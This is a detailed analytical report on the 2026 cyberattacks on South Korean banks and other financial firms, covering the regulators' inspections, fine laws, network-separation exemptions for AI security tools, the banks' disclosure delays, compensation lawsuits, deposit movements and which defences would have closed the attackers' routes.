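On 4 October the FSC chairman held an emergency meeting with the FSS, the FSI, industry associations and seven large firms. Claims Journal's *Korea Orders Security Checks After Finance-Sector Data Leaks* (2026) reports that he told the whole sector to inspect its systems quickly, and that regulators asked firms to report the results. Firms had to block outside access to their systems unless their work required it. Electronic Times' *금융위, 연쇄 해킹사태에 全금융권 소집* (2026) reports that the FSC warned it would hold firms strictly responsible for breaches caused by attacks similar to those regulators had already described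 to them.

The second leak at OK Savings Bank happened on 15 October, eleven days after the meeting. It could be an early test of that warning, but it is unclear whether the intruder used a method or address that regulators had shared.

President Lee Jae Myung ordered a thorough investigation on the day of the emergency meeting. Two days later he promised significant staff and money to limit the damage, Smalley reported, without giving an amount for either.

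On 14 October the FSC published its list of 16 victims and the results of the firms' self-checks. Firms had failed to heed warnings issued after earlier incidents, including the Lotte Card breach of 2025. According to Park, the FSC said it would review security practices across the sector and make chief executives and boards more accountable.

More firms reported breaches over the next three weeks, and on 5 November the FSC announced a wider inspection of about 580 firms, to finish by the end of the year (김, 2026, *한달 새 37곳 뚫렸다···금융당국, 全 금융권 '보안·내부통제' 점검*). The FSC chairman told every chief executive to set up an emergency team immediately, and said a financial company that could not protect its customers' information and assets had already lost its reason to exist (류, 2026, *이억원 금융위원장 “금융사 CEO, 비상대응반 즉시 꾸려라”…580곳 보안 전수점검 극약처방*).

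The October review had relied on firms to check themselves. According to *이찬진, 금융사 '해킹' CEO 책임 강조⋯'매출 3%' 과징금 추진* (성, 2026), FSS Governor Lee Chan-jin promised on 3 November to use all of his agency's IT specialists to verify the new checks. He also extended the checks to insurance agencies, moneylenders, cryptocurrency businesses and online lending platforms that the main law on electronic finance does not cover. Several firms on the October list are cryptocurrency businesses or online lending platforms.

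Inspectors will probably be able to verify little at many firms. The FSC announced the inspection with eight weeks left in the year, which works out at more than 70 firms a week. Inspectors could examine a few firms closely but would have to rely on paperwork for most.

### The consumer alert of 6 October

The "caution"-level alert came with a month-long special response period, during which financial firms had to monitor affected customers' transactions more closely, according to Newspim's *금융당국, 금융권 긴급 소집* (2026).

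Criminals could use news of the breach to deceive customers. 박 (2026), in *은행 해킹보다 무서운 2차 피해…‘유출 확인’ 문자 조심*, described text messages that invite people to check whether their data has leaked or to claim compensation, and the authorities advised customers to be wary of them. The safest course is to delete such messages without opening the link and to call the bank on the number on the back of a card.

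The FSC also recommended a service that blocks new loans and credit cards in a customer's name. The FSS runs a register that alerts financial firms in real time when someone's personal data has been exposed, so that they can restrict new accounts. Both measures help against criminals who pose as a customer to a bank. Shinhan's data is more likely to be used by criminals posing as the bank, and the measures help much less with that because a victim who believes the caller may send the money willingly. Victims who have already sent money can ask the bank or the police to freeze the payment.

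On 6 November the authorities extended the response period to the end of the year and kept the alert in place. By then they had received no reports of phone scams resulting from the leaks, according to *금융권 해킹 2차 피해 아직 없어···특별대응기간, 연말까지 연장* (이, 2026).

### Accountability for chief executives and boards

In November, the authorities were considering whether to make executives return performance bonuses after a breach, as 박 (2026) reported in *대형사도 예외 없었다···잇단 해킹에 증권사 CEO 책임론 확산*. The FSS governor has also said that large securities firms will face the same standard of management responsibility as banks.

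Experts told 박 that executives need clear grounds for exemption when an outside attack causes the breach. Almost every breach in this wave was an outside attack, so the rule would rarely apply if it exempted all such attacks. A narrower exemption could protect executives whose firms had tested the system, fixed known faults and watched for unusual activity, but still lost data to a previously unknown flaw.

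Penalties can also discourage honest reporting. In the October review, 130 firms admitted to deficiencies. If regulators later use those admissions as proof that executives knew about the weaknesses, other firms may report less next time. For the self-checks to remain useful, firms that report a fault early and repair it would need some protection.

### Fines and the law

The Credit Information Act already allows fines when a financial firm leaks personal credit information. An amendment in February 2020 raised the maximum from 3 per cent of the revenue related to the violation to 3 per cent of the firm's total revenue, according to iNews24's *금융사 개인정보 유출 과징금 손질* (2026).

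| Law or proposal | Maximum fine | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Credit Information Act | 3 per cent of total revenue | In force; the FSC is revising how it calculates fines |
| Rules on repeated or grossly negligent cyber incidents | 3 per cent of related revenue | In force since 1 October 2026 |
| Amendment to the Electronic Financial Transactions Act | 3 per cent of revenue | Bill, not yet passed on 3 November |
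| Digital asset law | 10 per cent of revenue | Draft published on 24 November |

Under the Credit Information Act, regulators use one of three rates: 50 per cent for a minor violation, 75 per cent for a serious one and 100 per cent for a very serious one. Suppose a bank has total revenue of 10 trillion won. Its maximum fine is:

0.03 × 10 trillion = 300 billion won

If regulators apply the three rates to that maximum, the fine would be 150, 225 or 300 billion won before any adjustment. The revenue figure is invented, but the example shows why the industry objects to the method. Even the lowest fine is more than the nearly 124 billion won that Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana together spent on information security in 2025.

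The FSC was already working on a more graduated system of fines when the breaches began. At a meeting on 16 September, officials and industry associations agreed that fines should depend more on the type of information leaked, the number of people affected and the harm done. They also discussed smaller fines for firms that take steps to prevent leaks or help customers recover. South Korea's general privacy law already uses rates from 1 to 90 per cent and excludes revenue unrelated to the violation.

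The bill to amend the Electronic Financial Transactions Act would impose fines of up to 3 per cent of revenue for breaches that result from poor basic controls or neglected weaknesses. The FSS governor wants parliament to pass it and regulators to apply it without exception. The Credit Information Act already has a 3 per cent maximum, so the bill may mainly change which failures regulators can punish. For example, BNK Busan's controls failed, but the leak exposed the names and phone numbers of outside developers, which are hardly credit information.

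The rules that took effect on 1 October cover companies that suffer serious cyber incidents repeatedly or through gross negligence, as 이 (2026) reported in *해킹사고 반복되면 매출 3% 징벌적 과징금...10월부터*. It is unclear whether they apply to banks, which fall under separate financial laws.

Cryptocurrency businesses face the largest potential increase. The draft digital asset law would make them compensate users for hacking losses even when they were not at fault, according to Financial News' *디지털자산업자, 해킹 피해 과실 없어도 배상* (2026). An exchange in Pravang's position would then legally have to repay its users.

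The aftermath of the Lotte Card breach suggests that reform could be slow. In September 2025 the vice chairman of the Financial Services Commission (FSC) met security chiefs after that year's attacks on the financial sector, according to the commission's *FSC Holds Meeting on Strengthening Capacity and Resilience against Cyberattacks* (2025). The FSC was then considering punitive fines, public disclosure of firms' security status and more authority for their security chiefs, according to GRC Report's *South Korea’s Financial Regulator Pushes for Stronger Cyber Defenses in Banking Sector*. More than 13 months later, the head of the FSS was still asking parliament to approve the fines.

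Reports of the regulators' announcements up to 1 December mention no fine or other sanction against any of the 16 firms on the October list. Regulators first have to establish what each firm did wrong, which can take more than two months. Any higher penalties parliament passes next year would normally apply only to later violations, so any sanctions against Shinhan and the others would probably be set under existing law.

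### Incentives to spend, and more frequent tests

Until the law changes, the FSS may encourage financial firms to invest in security by varying the levy they pay towards the cost of supervision. The governor said his agency would look into this. He also told executives to increase their security budgets and staff for next year.

Penetration tests found over 20 per cent more weaknesses in the banking sector last year than the year before, while security investment fell at the three major banks with comparable figures, according to 예 (2026), in *은행 '보안 구멍' 20% 늘었는데 정보보호 투자는 되레 줄어*. The increase does not necessarily mean that security got worse, since better testers also find more weaknesses. A levy based on spending could reward a bank for buying an expensive product even if its loan-broker website remained untested.

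The FSC's draft rules of 18 November address that second problem more directly. Financial firms with assets of at least 2 trillion won and at least 300 regular staff would have to assess their security weaknesses twice a year instead of once. All firms under the electronic finance law would have to list every computer system they own, rank it by importance and name someone responsible for it, as 도 (2026) reported in *대형 금융사 보안 취약 점검 연 2회 확대⋯이달부터 조기 시행*.

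The draft would also extend the assessments to supporting systems, as the FSC had proposed earlier in the month. The existing rules did not clearly define which systems to assess, so firms concentrated on core systems and sometimes left out supporting ones. The loan-broker service and the employee work system that the attacker entered were outside the regular checks, according to Newspim's *금융당국, 해킹 우려 확대에 보안 강화책 '조속 발표'* (2026).

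The FSC could also demand an immediate assessment when several firms suffer similar attacks or when someone discovers a serious flaw in widely used software. It hopes to bring the rules into force in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, it planned to introduce the twice-yearly tests and the wider scope from 30 November as administrative guidance, which has no legal force.

In early October the FSC had also planned stronger powers to make firms fix weaknesses found in tests, but 도's account of the November draft mentions none. Firms must still submit a repair plan with their test results, but such plans have not cleared the banks' backlog.

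### Network separation

Network separation keeps internal systems off the internet, so an employee who handles accounts on an internal computer may need a second computer to open an outside website.

South Korea introduced the rule in 2013, after malware wiped computers at several banks and broadcasters that March. Separation makes it harder for malware in an email or on a website to spread from an employee's computer to the systems that run accounts. It can also stop an intruder from sending stolen files directly to the internet.

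The rule offers much less protection to services that must accept outside connections, such as those breached at Shinhan and KB Kookmin. A senior official said on 4 October that the rule had little direct connection with the leaks, according to 박 and 조 (2026), in *AI는 AI로 맞선다더니… 무더기 해킹사고에 망분리 속도조절 [AI 해킹 후폭풍]*.

Network separation makes AI defences harder to use because the strongest models run on their developers' computers. A bank must send its source code over the internet to have one of these models search it for faults, and must do the same with its access records to have an outside service check them for signs of an attack. At the audit of 8 October, the lawmaker Park Min-gyu said the rule has exceptions for some cloud services but not for AI services used for security, according to 도 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 이억원 금융위원장 "AI 공격은 AI로 막아야"⋯망분리 완화 추진*.

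A bank could avoid the problem by running a downloadable model on its own servers, but this takes equipment and expertise. According to Park, savings banks have about six security staff on average.

A simple cap on the number of customers each broker could look up might have stopped the intruder at Shinhan long before they reached 25,000 customers, so cloud-based AI was not necessary to limit the loss. AI defences are easier to justify for finding flaws in advance, especially those a conventional scanner would miss.

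#### The exemptions so far

The Financial Services Commission (FSC) began a programme of exemptions from the network separation rules in May, four months before the breaches. It offered selected firms a one-year no-action letter, a regulator's written promise not to penalise something the rules would otherwise forbid. According to the FSC's *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector* (2026), firms could use outside AI models and online security software only to defend themselves, had to take other precautions in place of network separation, and had to report what they learned.

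도 (2026) reported in *금융권 AI 보안 문턱 낮춘다…망분리 완화 대상 75곳으로 확대* that in the first tests, AI models analysed millions of lines of source code within hours, and the results did not depend on the skill of the bank's security staff. But Park Min-gyu pointed out that only 20 of the 49 eligible firms had applied. He thought firms were reluctant to pay for a system they might have to switch off after a year, because the exemption had no provision for renewal.

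In September the FSC lowered the size requirements, which raised the number of eligible firms to 75. It planned to choose up to 15 of them on 7 October. On 4 October its chairman called for defences that use AI against AI to be built quickly, but two days later the FSC postponed the announcement.

Shinhan, Hana and Woori had all taken part in the first round. Shinhan and Hana then lost customer data, while Woori found no leak. The exemption therefore did not guarantee protection, but three banks are too few to show whether it helped. The first round was due to select firms only in June or July, and an AI model that searches one system for faults will not find faults in another system it was not given to search.

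The October attacks were a poor test of the network separation rule. The attacker concentrated on supporting systems, and there is no public evidence of a serious attempt to get from them into a core banking system. Supporters of the rule argue that it kept the banks' most important information safe, and they may be right.

#### The risks of looser rules

Each new connection between an internal system and an outside service gives intruders another possible way in. NewsWay's *'빗장 풀려다 해킹 폭탄'···금융 망분리 완화 왜 멈춰 섰나* (2026) reports calls for proof that firms' replacement security works before the FSC loosens the network separation rule. An intruder who gets into a broker's website may find little more than loan applications, but if the site is connected to the core banking system, the same break-in could become much larger.

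The usual replacement is zero trust, in which a firm keeps checking what users and programs are allowed to do even after they have entered its network. Heo Se-kyung, a department head at the FSI, said at a conference on 12 November that firms must stop assuming that anyone inside the network can be trusted, according to iNews24's *망분리 완화 앞둔 금융권…제로트러스트 전환·보안 투자 과제* (2026).

Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told the same conference that firms should plan for successful break-ins and control the paths from one system to another. His company sells products that do this, but the advice fits the October attacks well. Carrying it out is hard because zero trust depends on authentication and authorization everywhere, and some firms in the October review lacked proper checks even on systems open to outsiders. Jeon Sang-mi of PwC Consulting suggested investment plans of three to five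 years.

The government has already returned to loosening the rule. By 26 October the FSS was considering lifting it completely for firms with strong AI security, NewsWay reported. On 1 December the FSC announced that it would widen the exceptions for testing new technology and seek to remove the rule altogether for firms with advanced security, according to iNews24's *금융권 AI 전환 속도 낸다* (2026). A new public-private task force will work out the details from December. The rule remains in force for firms without an exemption.

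The December plan is meant to help financial firms use AI throughout their business, not just to defend against hackers. It would also let them share some customer information with affiliates and business partners. The breaches are a reason to allow AI tools that look for weaknesses, but not to spread customer data across more companies, each of which would have to protect its copy.

### The breach at the Financial Security Institute

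On 9 November, the FSI discovered that an intruder had broken into its online assessment system. Four days earlier, the FSC had announced its wider inspection from one of the FSI's offices.

The intruder took several hundred items of personal data about employees of financial firms, including partly hidden names, email addresses and phone numbers. Some documents that firms had submitted for their assessments also appear to have leaked. The stolen data did not include resident registration numbers or personal credit information, and the website was not one of the FSI's core security systems, according to iNews24's *금융보안원도 해킹 당했다* (2026). How the intruder got in and the full extent of the leak were still unknown on 10 November. Segye Ilbo's *‘사이버위협 수문장’ 금융보안원도 뚫렸다* (2026) reported that the authorities had ordered the FSI to check its systems again.

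The documents could be more useful to an attacker than the contact details. A firm that reports honestly may state which safeguards it lacks and when it expects to add them, and an intruder who reads this can start with the weakest firm instead of probing hundreds. The contact details are also a risk, because someone who knows which employee handles a firm's assessment could pose as the FSI and ask for a corrected document or a password.

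No published evidence shows that the attacker who hit the banks also broke into the FSI. As in the bank attacks, the intruder entered a supporting system rather than a core one, but such systems are common targets, so this is weak evidence that the same attacker was responsible. Reports of the FSI breach do not mention ARTEX or any of the internet addresses from the October attacks.

The breach also shows a risk in the new testing rules. Large firms will have to send the authorities twice as many assessments of their weaknesses, covering more systems, along with repair plans. Regulators need these reports to check whether firms are fixing the weaknesses, but an attacker who stole them would learn where the firms are vulnerable.

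## How did the banks respond, and would their plans prevent a repeat?

Shinhan told the public about its leak within a day of confirming it. KB Kookmin took longer, and its first count was far too low. The largest banks have since promised more money, staff and AI-based defences, but these would have stopped the October attacks only if the banks had applied them to their supporting systems.

### Detection and disclosure

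Shinhan confirmed on the afternoon of 30 September that an outsider had taken customers' data, according to 윤's *신한은행 고객 2만5천 명 대출 관련 개인정보 외부 유출* (2026). It reported the leak to the FSS that afternoon, NewsTomato wrote, and apologised publicly the next day. The bank blocked outside internet addresses, suspended the affected services and opened a call centre. Lee reported that customers could check on the bank's website or app whether their data had leaked. The app is harder for criminals to imitate than a text message with a link.

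Shinhan took 15 hours and 26 minutes to notice the attack and Hana took 41 hours and 44 minutes, according to figures that the lawmaker Kim Jae-sub released in October (임, 2026, *4년 만에 모인 5대 은행장…해킹 사과·이자 장사 해명 '진땀'*).

| Bank | Delay | First public count | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shinhan | 15 hours 26 minutes to notice the attack | About 25,000, on 1 October | 25,729 |
| Hana | 41 hours 44 minutes to notice the attack | 89, on 2 October | No revision reported |
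| KB Kookmin | About 80 hours to confirm a leak | 119, on 2 October | 2,210, on 26 October |

If Shinhan's intruder collected records at a steady rate for 15 hours, they took about one customer's data every two seconds. At that rate, an alarm that shut down the service after one hour would have limited the loss to about 1,700 people. But Hana took almost three times as long to notice its attack and lost the data of only 89 customers, so the damage does not depend on the delay alone.

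KB Kookmin's 80 hours seem instead to start when the bank noticed the first attack, before it knew that data had leaked. Another lawmaker, Kim Yong-man, said that the attacks began on 27 September and that one on 29 September, through an internet address in Vietnam, took the data of 81 customers. Counted from the first attack, the 80 hours ended between the morning of 30 September and the morning of 1 October, so the bank probably knew about the leak for a day or two before it told the public.

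Kim also said that KB Kookmin had reported to the FSS just before the legal deadline, and he raised suspicions that someone had deleted activity logs and ordered a cover-up. The bank's chief executive, Lee Hwan-ju, said he had neither given nor heard of such an order. No published evidence supports the allegation. If logs were deleted, investigators might be unable to match KB Kookmin's records with the session records that CrowdStrike found.

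The online lending platforms PFCT and Mouda, which posted notices two days after their intrusions, compare well with the banks.

The Personal Information Protection Commission, South Korea's privacy regulator, is examining whether Shinhan and Yegaram Savings Bank protected customers' data properly and met their duties to report the leaks and notify customers. It has made both breaches priority cases, which it aims to finish within 12 months, iNews24 reported on 8 October, before KB Kookmin revised its count. Since 11 September the privacy law has allowed fines of up to 10 per cent of total revenue for some violations. Neither breach comes near the 10 million victims needed to qualify by size, but regulators can also apply this limit to firms that repeat a violation or ignore an order to correct one.

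### The parliamentary audit of 19 October

The heads of KB Kookmin, Shinhan, Hana, Woori and NH NongHyup testified at parliament's audit of the FSS on 19 October. Lawmakers had not called all five to the same audit since 2022, according to *CEOs of major banks grilled at Assembly audit over AI cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026). The heads of KB Kookmin and Shinhan apologised. KB Kookmin's chief promised enough money and staff to strengthen the bank's security against AI-powered attacks. A week later, the bank announced that its breach was almost 19 times as large as it had first reported.

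Hana's chief executive, Lee Ho-seoung, promised to compensate customers in full for any losses. He also promised a larger security budget, more staff and AI-based security systems. *신한은행, 2만5000명 정보 유출* (임, 2026) reports that Shinhan's chief had made the same promise of compensation on 1 October. Hana had confirmed no customer losses by the time of the audit, so it had paid no compensation.

Woori's chief, Jung Jin-wan, said his bank faced around 200 hacking attempts a day and felt lucky to have escaped harm. The number of attempts a bank has blocked is a poor guide to its security. *Hacking attempts on BOK, state lenders top 1 million* (Choi, 2026) reports that the Korea Development Bank logged 399,379 attempts from 2020 to September 2026 and said none had led to a breach. In December, the bank confirmed that hackers had taken customers' credit information.

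Lawmakers also asked about the banks' unspent security budgets. In 2025 the five banks and three internet-only banks budgeted 397.8 billion won for information security and spent 274.4 billion, or 69 per cent, according to *5대 은행장, 4년 만에 국감 증인 동시 출석…해킹 사고·보안 투자 도마* (이, 2026). The share had been 74.5 per cent in 2023 and 70.8 per cent in 2024. The unspent 123 billion won is almost as much as Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana together spent on information security in 2025.

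The comparison between banks does not support blaming the breaches simply on unspent budgets. KB Kookmin, which lost data, spent 58 per cent of its budget, a larger share than the 53 per cent spent by NongHyup, which found no leak.

FSS Governor Lee Chan-jin promised a thorough investigation and encouraged firms to use AI against AI-powered attacks. He also wanted financial firms to share information about leaked personal data and respond to signs of its misuse, according to 이데일리's *해킹 사태에 고개 숙인 5대 은행장* (2026). These measures, like the FSS's existing register of exposed data, would help mainly against criminals who pose as customers.

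In *4년 만에 나란히 선 은행장들이 남긴 것*, a column on the audit, 임 (2026) complained that the bank chiefs had mostly repeated earlier promises and that lawmakers had failed to obtain deadlines. 임 thought the lawmakers should have asked why the banks had not spent their budgets, and at which step KB Kookmin's response had failed after it detected the first attack. These are good questions, because increasing a bank's budget will not help if it cannot spend the money it already has.

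### Compensation and lawsuits

A promise to cover losses in full will rarely help victims of phone scams if customers must prove where a loss came from, because these victims can seldom do so. Kim Jae-sub criticised the banks at the audit for leaving that burden to customers, and 임's column noted that lawmakers had not established what criteria the banks would use for compensation.

Victims can also claim up to 3 million won under the privacy law without proving a specific loss. The company is liable unless it proves that it did not act intentionally or negligently. By 7 October a law firm in Seoul was recruiting Shinhan customers for a damages suit, according to Financial News' *은행권 '해킹 피해'에 집단소송 움직임* (2026). The firm was considering claims of 100,000 to 300,000 won per customer. 이데일리 wrote that the customers wanted compensation for distress, since none had yet reported losing money. There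 is no public report that the firm has filed the suit.

Courts have often awarded 100,000 won per person in such cases, including after the 2014 leaks at three card companies and the 2016 hack of the online retailer Interpark. The law firm charges 10,000 won to join and 10 per cent of any award, so a customer who won 100,000 won would keep:

100,000 − 10,000 − 10,000 = 80,000 won

That is about $60, but customers could also receive nothing. In December 2025 the Supreme Court rejected a claim for 300,000 won over a leak at the document-sharing site Happy Campus, ruling that the law does not require compensation when there was clearly no harm. Courts must consider what type of data leaked, whether outsiders could have seen it and whether further harm is likely. Shinhan's customers seem to have a stronger case than many, because someone deliberately took details of their incomes and borrowing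 limits, and the suspected attacker looked for a place to sell Korean data.

Even if the customers won their lawsuit outright, it would cost Shinhan little. If all 25,729 joined and each won 100,000 won, the bank would pay about 2.6 billion won. If a tenth joined, it would pay about 260 million won. South Korea's class-action law covers only certain securities cases, such as accounting fraud and market manipulation, and the bank breaches have revived calls for a general one, according to *"10만원 받으면 끝인가"...銀해킹 계기 '전면 집단소송법' 부상* (이, 2026). A law that automatically included every victim would give banks a stronger financial reason to prevent leaks.

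Mediation has not been an easy alternative. After earlier breaches, mediators proposed 100,000 won for each Coupang victim and 300,000 won for each victim at the telecoms company SK Telecom. Both companies rejected the proposals, which were therefore not binding.

### Did the breaches cause the fall in deposits?

Demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, fell at the five largest banks from 675.5 trillion won on 30 September to 655.4 trillion on 11 October, according to Park's *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (2026). The drop was 20.1 trillion won ($15 billion), or about 3 per cent. The timing suggests that worried customers withdrew their money, and the headline of 예's *해킹 불안했나… 5대銀 요구불예금 20兆 썰물* (2026) also presents fear of hacking as a possible reason.

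But demand deposits had fallen just as quickly, by an average of about 1.8 trillion won a day, before anyone reported a breach. The same banks lost 56.4 trillion won of them in July, the largest monthly fall in more than six years, according to *금리상승기 예금으로 몰리는 뭉칫돈* (임, 2026). The fall accelerated after the central bank raised its interest rate in mid-July.

Much of the money that left demand deposits over the summer went into term deposits, which pay more interest but tie up the money for a fixed period. 임 (2026) reported in *5대 은행, 입출식예금 51조 줄때 정기예금 60조↑* that the five banks' term deposits grew by almost 60 trillion won between the end of June and 18 September. In the first days of October, however, term deposits also fell, by more than 2.7 trillion won, after rising for five months, so some money seems to have left the banks altogether.

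*집값 상승·‘빚투’에 10월 가계대출 2.6조 늘어… 은행 예금 11조 ↑* (송, 2026) reported on 25 October that bank deposits had grown by 11 trillion won that month, as money that had gone into shares earlier in the year returned. *“믿었던 기업마저 돈 뺀다”* (서 and 박, 2026) reported that companies' term deposits had meanwhile started to fall. If companies were withdrawing money while total deposits rose, households were probably depositing more, even though they are the customers one would expect a data leak to frighten.

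Customers may have returned because of higher interest rates rather than renewed confidence. 이데일리 reported that banks had raised their three-month deposit rates above 3 per cent and offered up to 4 per cent on special deposits.

The breaches may have caused some of the withdrawals, but the published figures do not show how much. Comparing withdrawals at each bank would be a better test, but the reported totals combine all five banks. If customers withdrew money because of the breaches, Woori and NongHyup should have lost proportionally less than Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana.

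### The banks' spending plans

KB Kookmin has an information security budget of 86.1 billion won this year and wants to exceed 100 billion in 2027. If it again spent only 58 per cent of its budget, it would spend 58 billion won out of 100 billion, well below the amount budgeted this year. Shinhan promised the highest budget in the industry but gave no amount. Woori was considering raising its spending on security systems by more than 20 per cent and its number of specialists by at least 10 per cent.

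The banks also plan to use AI in different ways, Park reported:

- Woori already uses Xint, a tool from the South Korean company Theori that generates attack scenarios and runs penetration tests.
- Hana is working on automated penetration testing and on systems that respond in real time to attacks on devices and servers.
- KB Kookmin is testing AI defences with several security companies, while its own ethical hackers check how well active defences cope with AI-driven attacks.
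- NongHyup plans to introduce an AI red-teaming system in the second half of 2027 to look for weaknesses in its AI models, data and services.

Woori's use of Xint may have helped it avoid a leak, but so may its restriction of logins to designated devices.

### AI defences or basic security?

The main argument for AI defences is speed. A bank official told Park that security staff cannot keep up manually with attacks that use AI, and the delays at Shinhan and Hana support this. A system that monitors for unusual activity at night could have alerted staff much sooner.

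KB Kookmin reportedly detected an attack on 27 September and still lost data two days later. Besides alarms, banks need a person or program that can shut down the affected service quickly. Supporting systems are a sensible place to start with automatic shutdowns, because a bank can more easily accept a false alarm that locks out loan brokers for an hour than one that stops all card payments.

Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, who blamed poor security for the attacker's success, told Moon that banks should fix basic weaknesses alongside their AI defences. CrowdStrike sells security products, but his advice does not require buying an AI product. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly found in November that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted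 hacks* (2026).

The known routes of entry mostly support Meyers's view. The table shows how well each measure addresses those routes, based on what is public about the faults. Much less is known about the faults at KB Kookmin and Hana than about those at Shinhan.

| Measure | Would it have closed a known route? |
|---|---|
| Check every request for a valid login and permission to see that customer | Yes at Shinhan, and probably elsewhere if the fault was similar |
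| Accept only registered devices, as Woori does | Probably for the staff systems at KB Kookmin and Hana, unless the intruder could bypass that check too |
| Keep loan-broker services off the internet | Yes at Shinhan, but brokers would lose a convenient service |
| Limit the number of look-ups and raise an alarm | No, but it would have greatly reduced Shinhan's loss |
| Run AI penetration tests | Only if the bank included the supporting system and repaired the fault |
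| Respond automatically in real time | Not the route itself, but it could have cut the intrusion short |
| Test the bank's own AI systems, as NongHyup plans | Probably not, unless the tests also covered broker and staff services |
| Increase budgets and staff | Not unless the bank used them for one of the measures above |

Hyundai Capital could have reduced its loss even more simply, by giving the page where customers look up home-loan agents no access to the agents' resident registration numbers. Customers need an agent's name and phone number, but not the registration number. Without that access, an intruder who broke into the page could not have taken the numbers from it.

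AI testing could still be very useful, because it could make regular checks of neglected systems affordable. Over five years, penetration tests at 20 banks found 4,770 weaknesses, of which only 109 (2.3 per cent) remained unrepaired in October, according to 이. However, one serious flaw can be enough for an intruder. The regular checks also left out Shinhan's broker service and KB Kookmin's employee system, so repairing the weaknesses they found faster would not necessarily have helped either bank.

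Banks therefore need a complete list of the systems outsiders can reach before they can get much from an AI tester. Next they need to check logins and permissions on each system, remove data the system does not need and limit how much one user can collect. Automated monitoring also gives useful protection, especially against flaws nobody has found.

The banks' announced plans would probably stop an intruder from using the same fault in the same service again. They are less convincing as protection for other forgotten websites, because they specify budgets and tools but give few deadlines for finding and securing such systems. OK Savings Bank has already had a second leak, through a different website.
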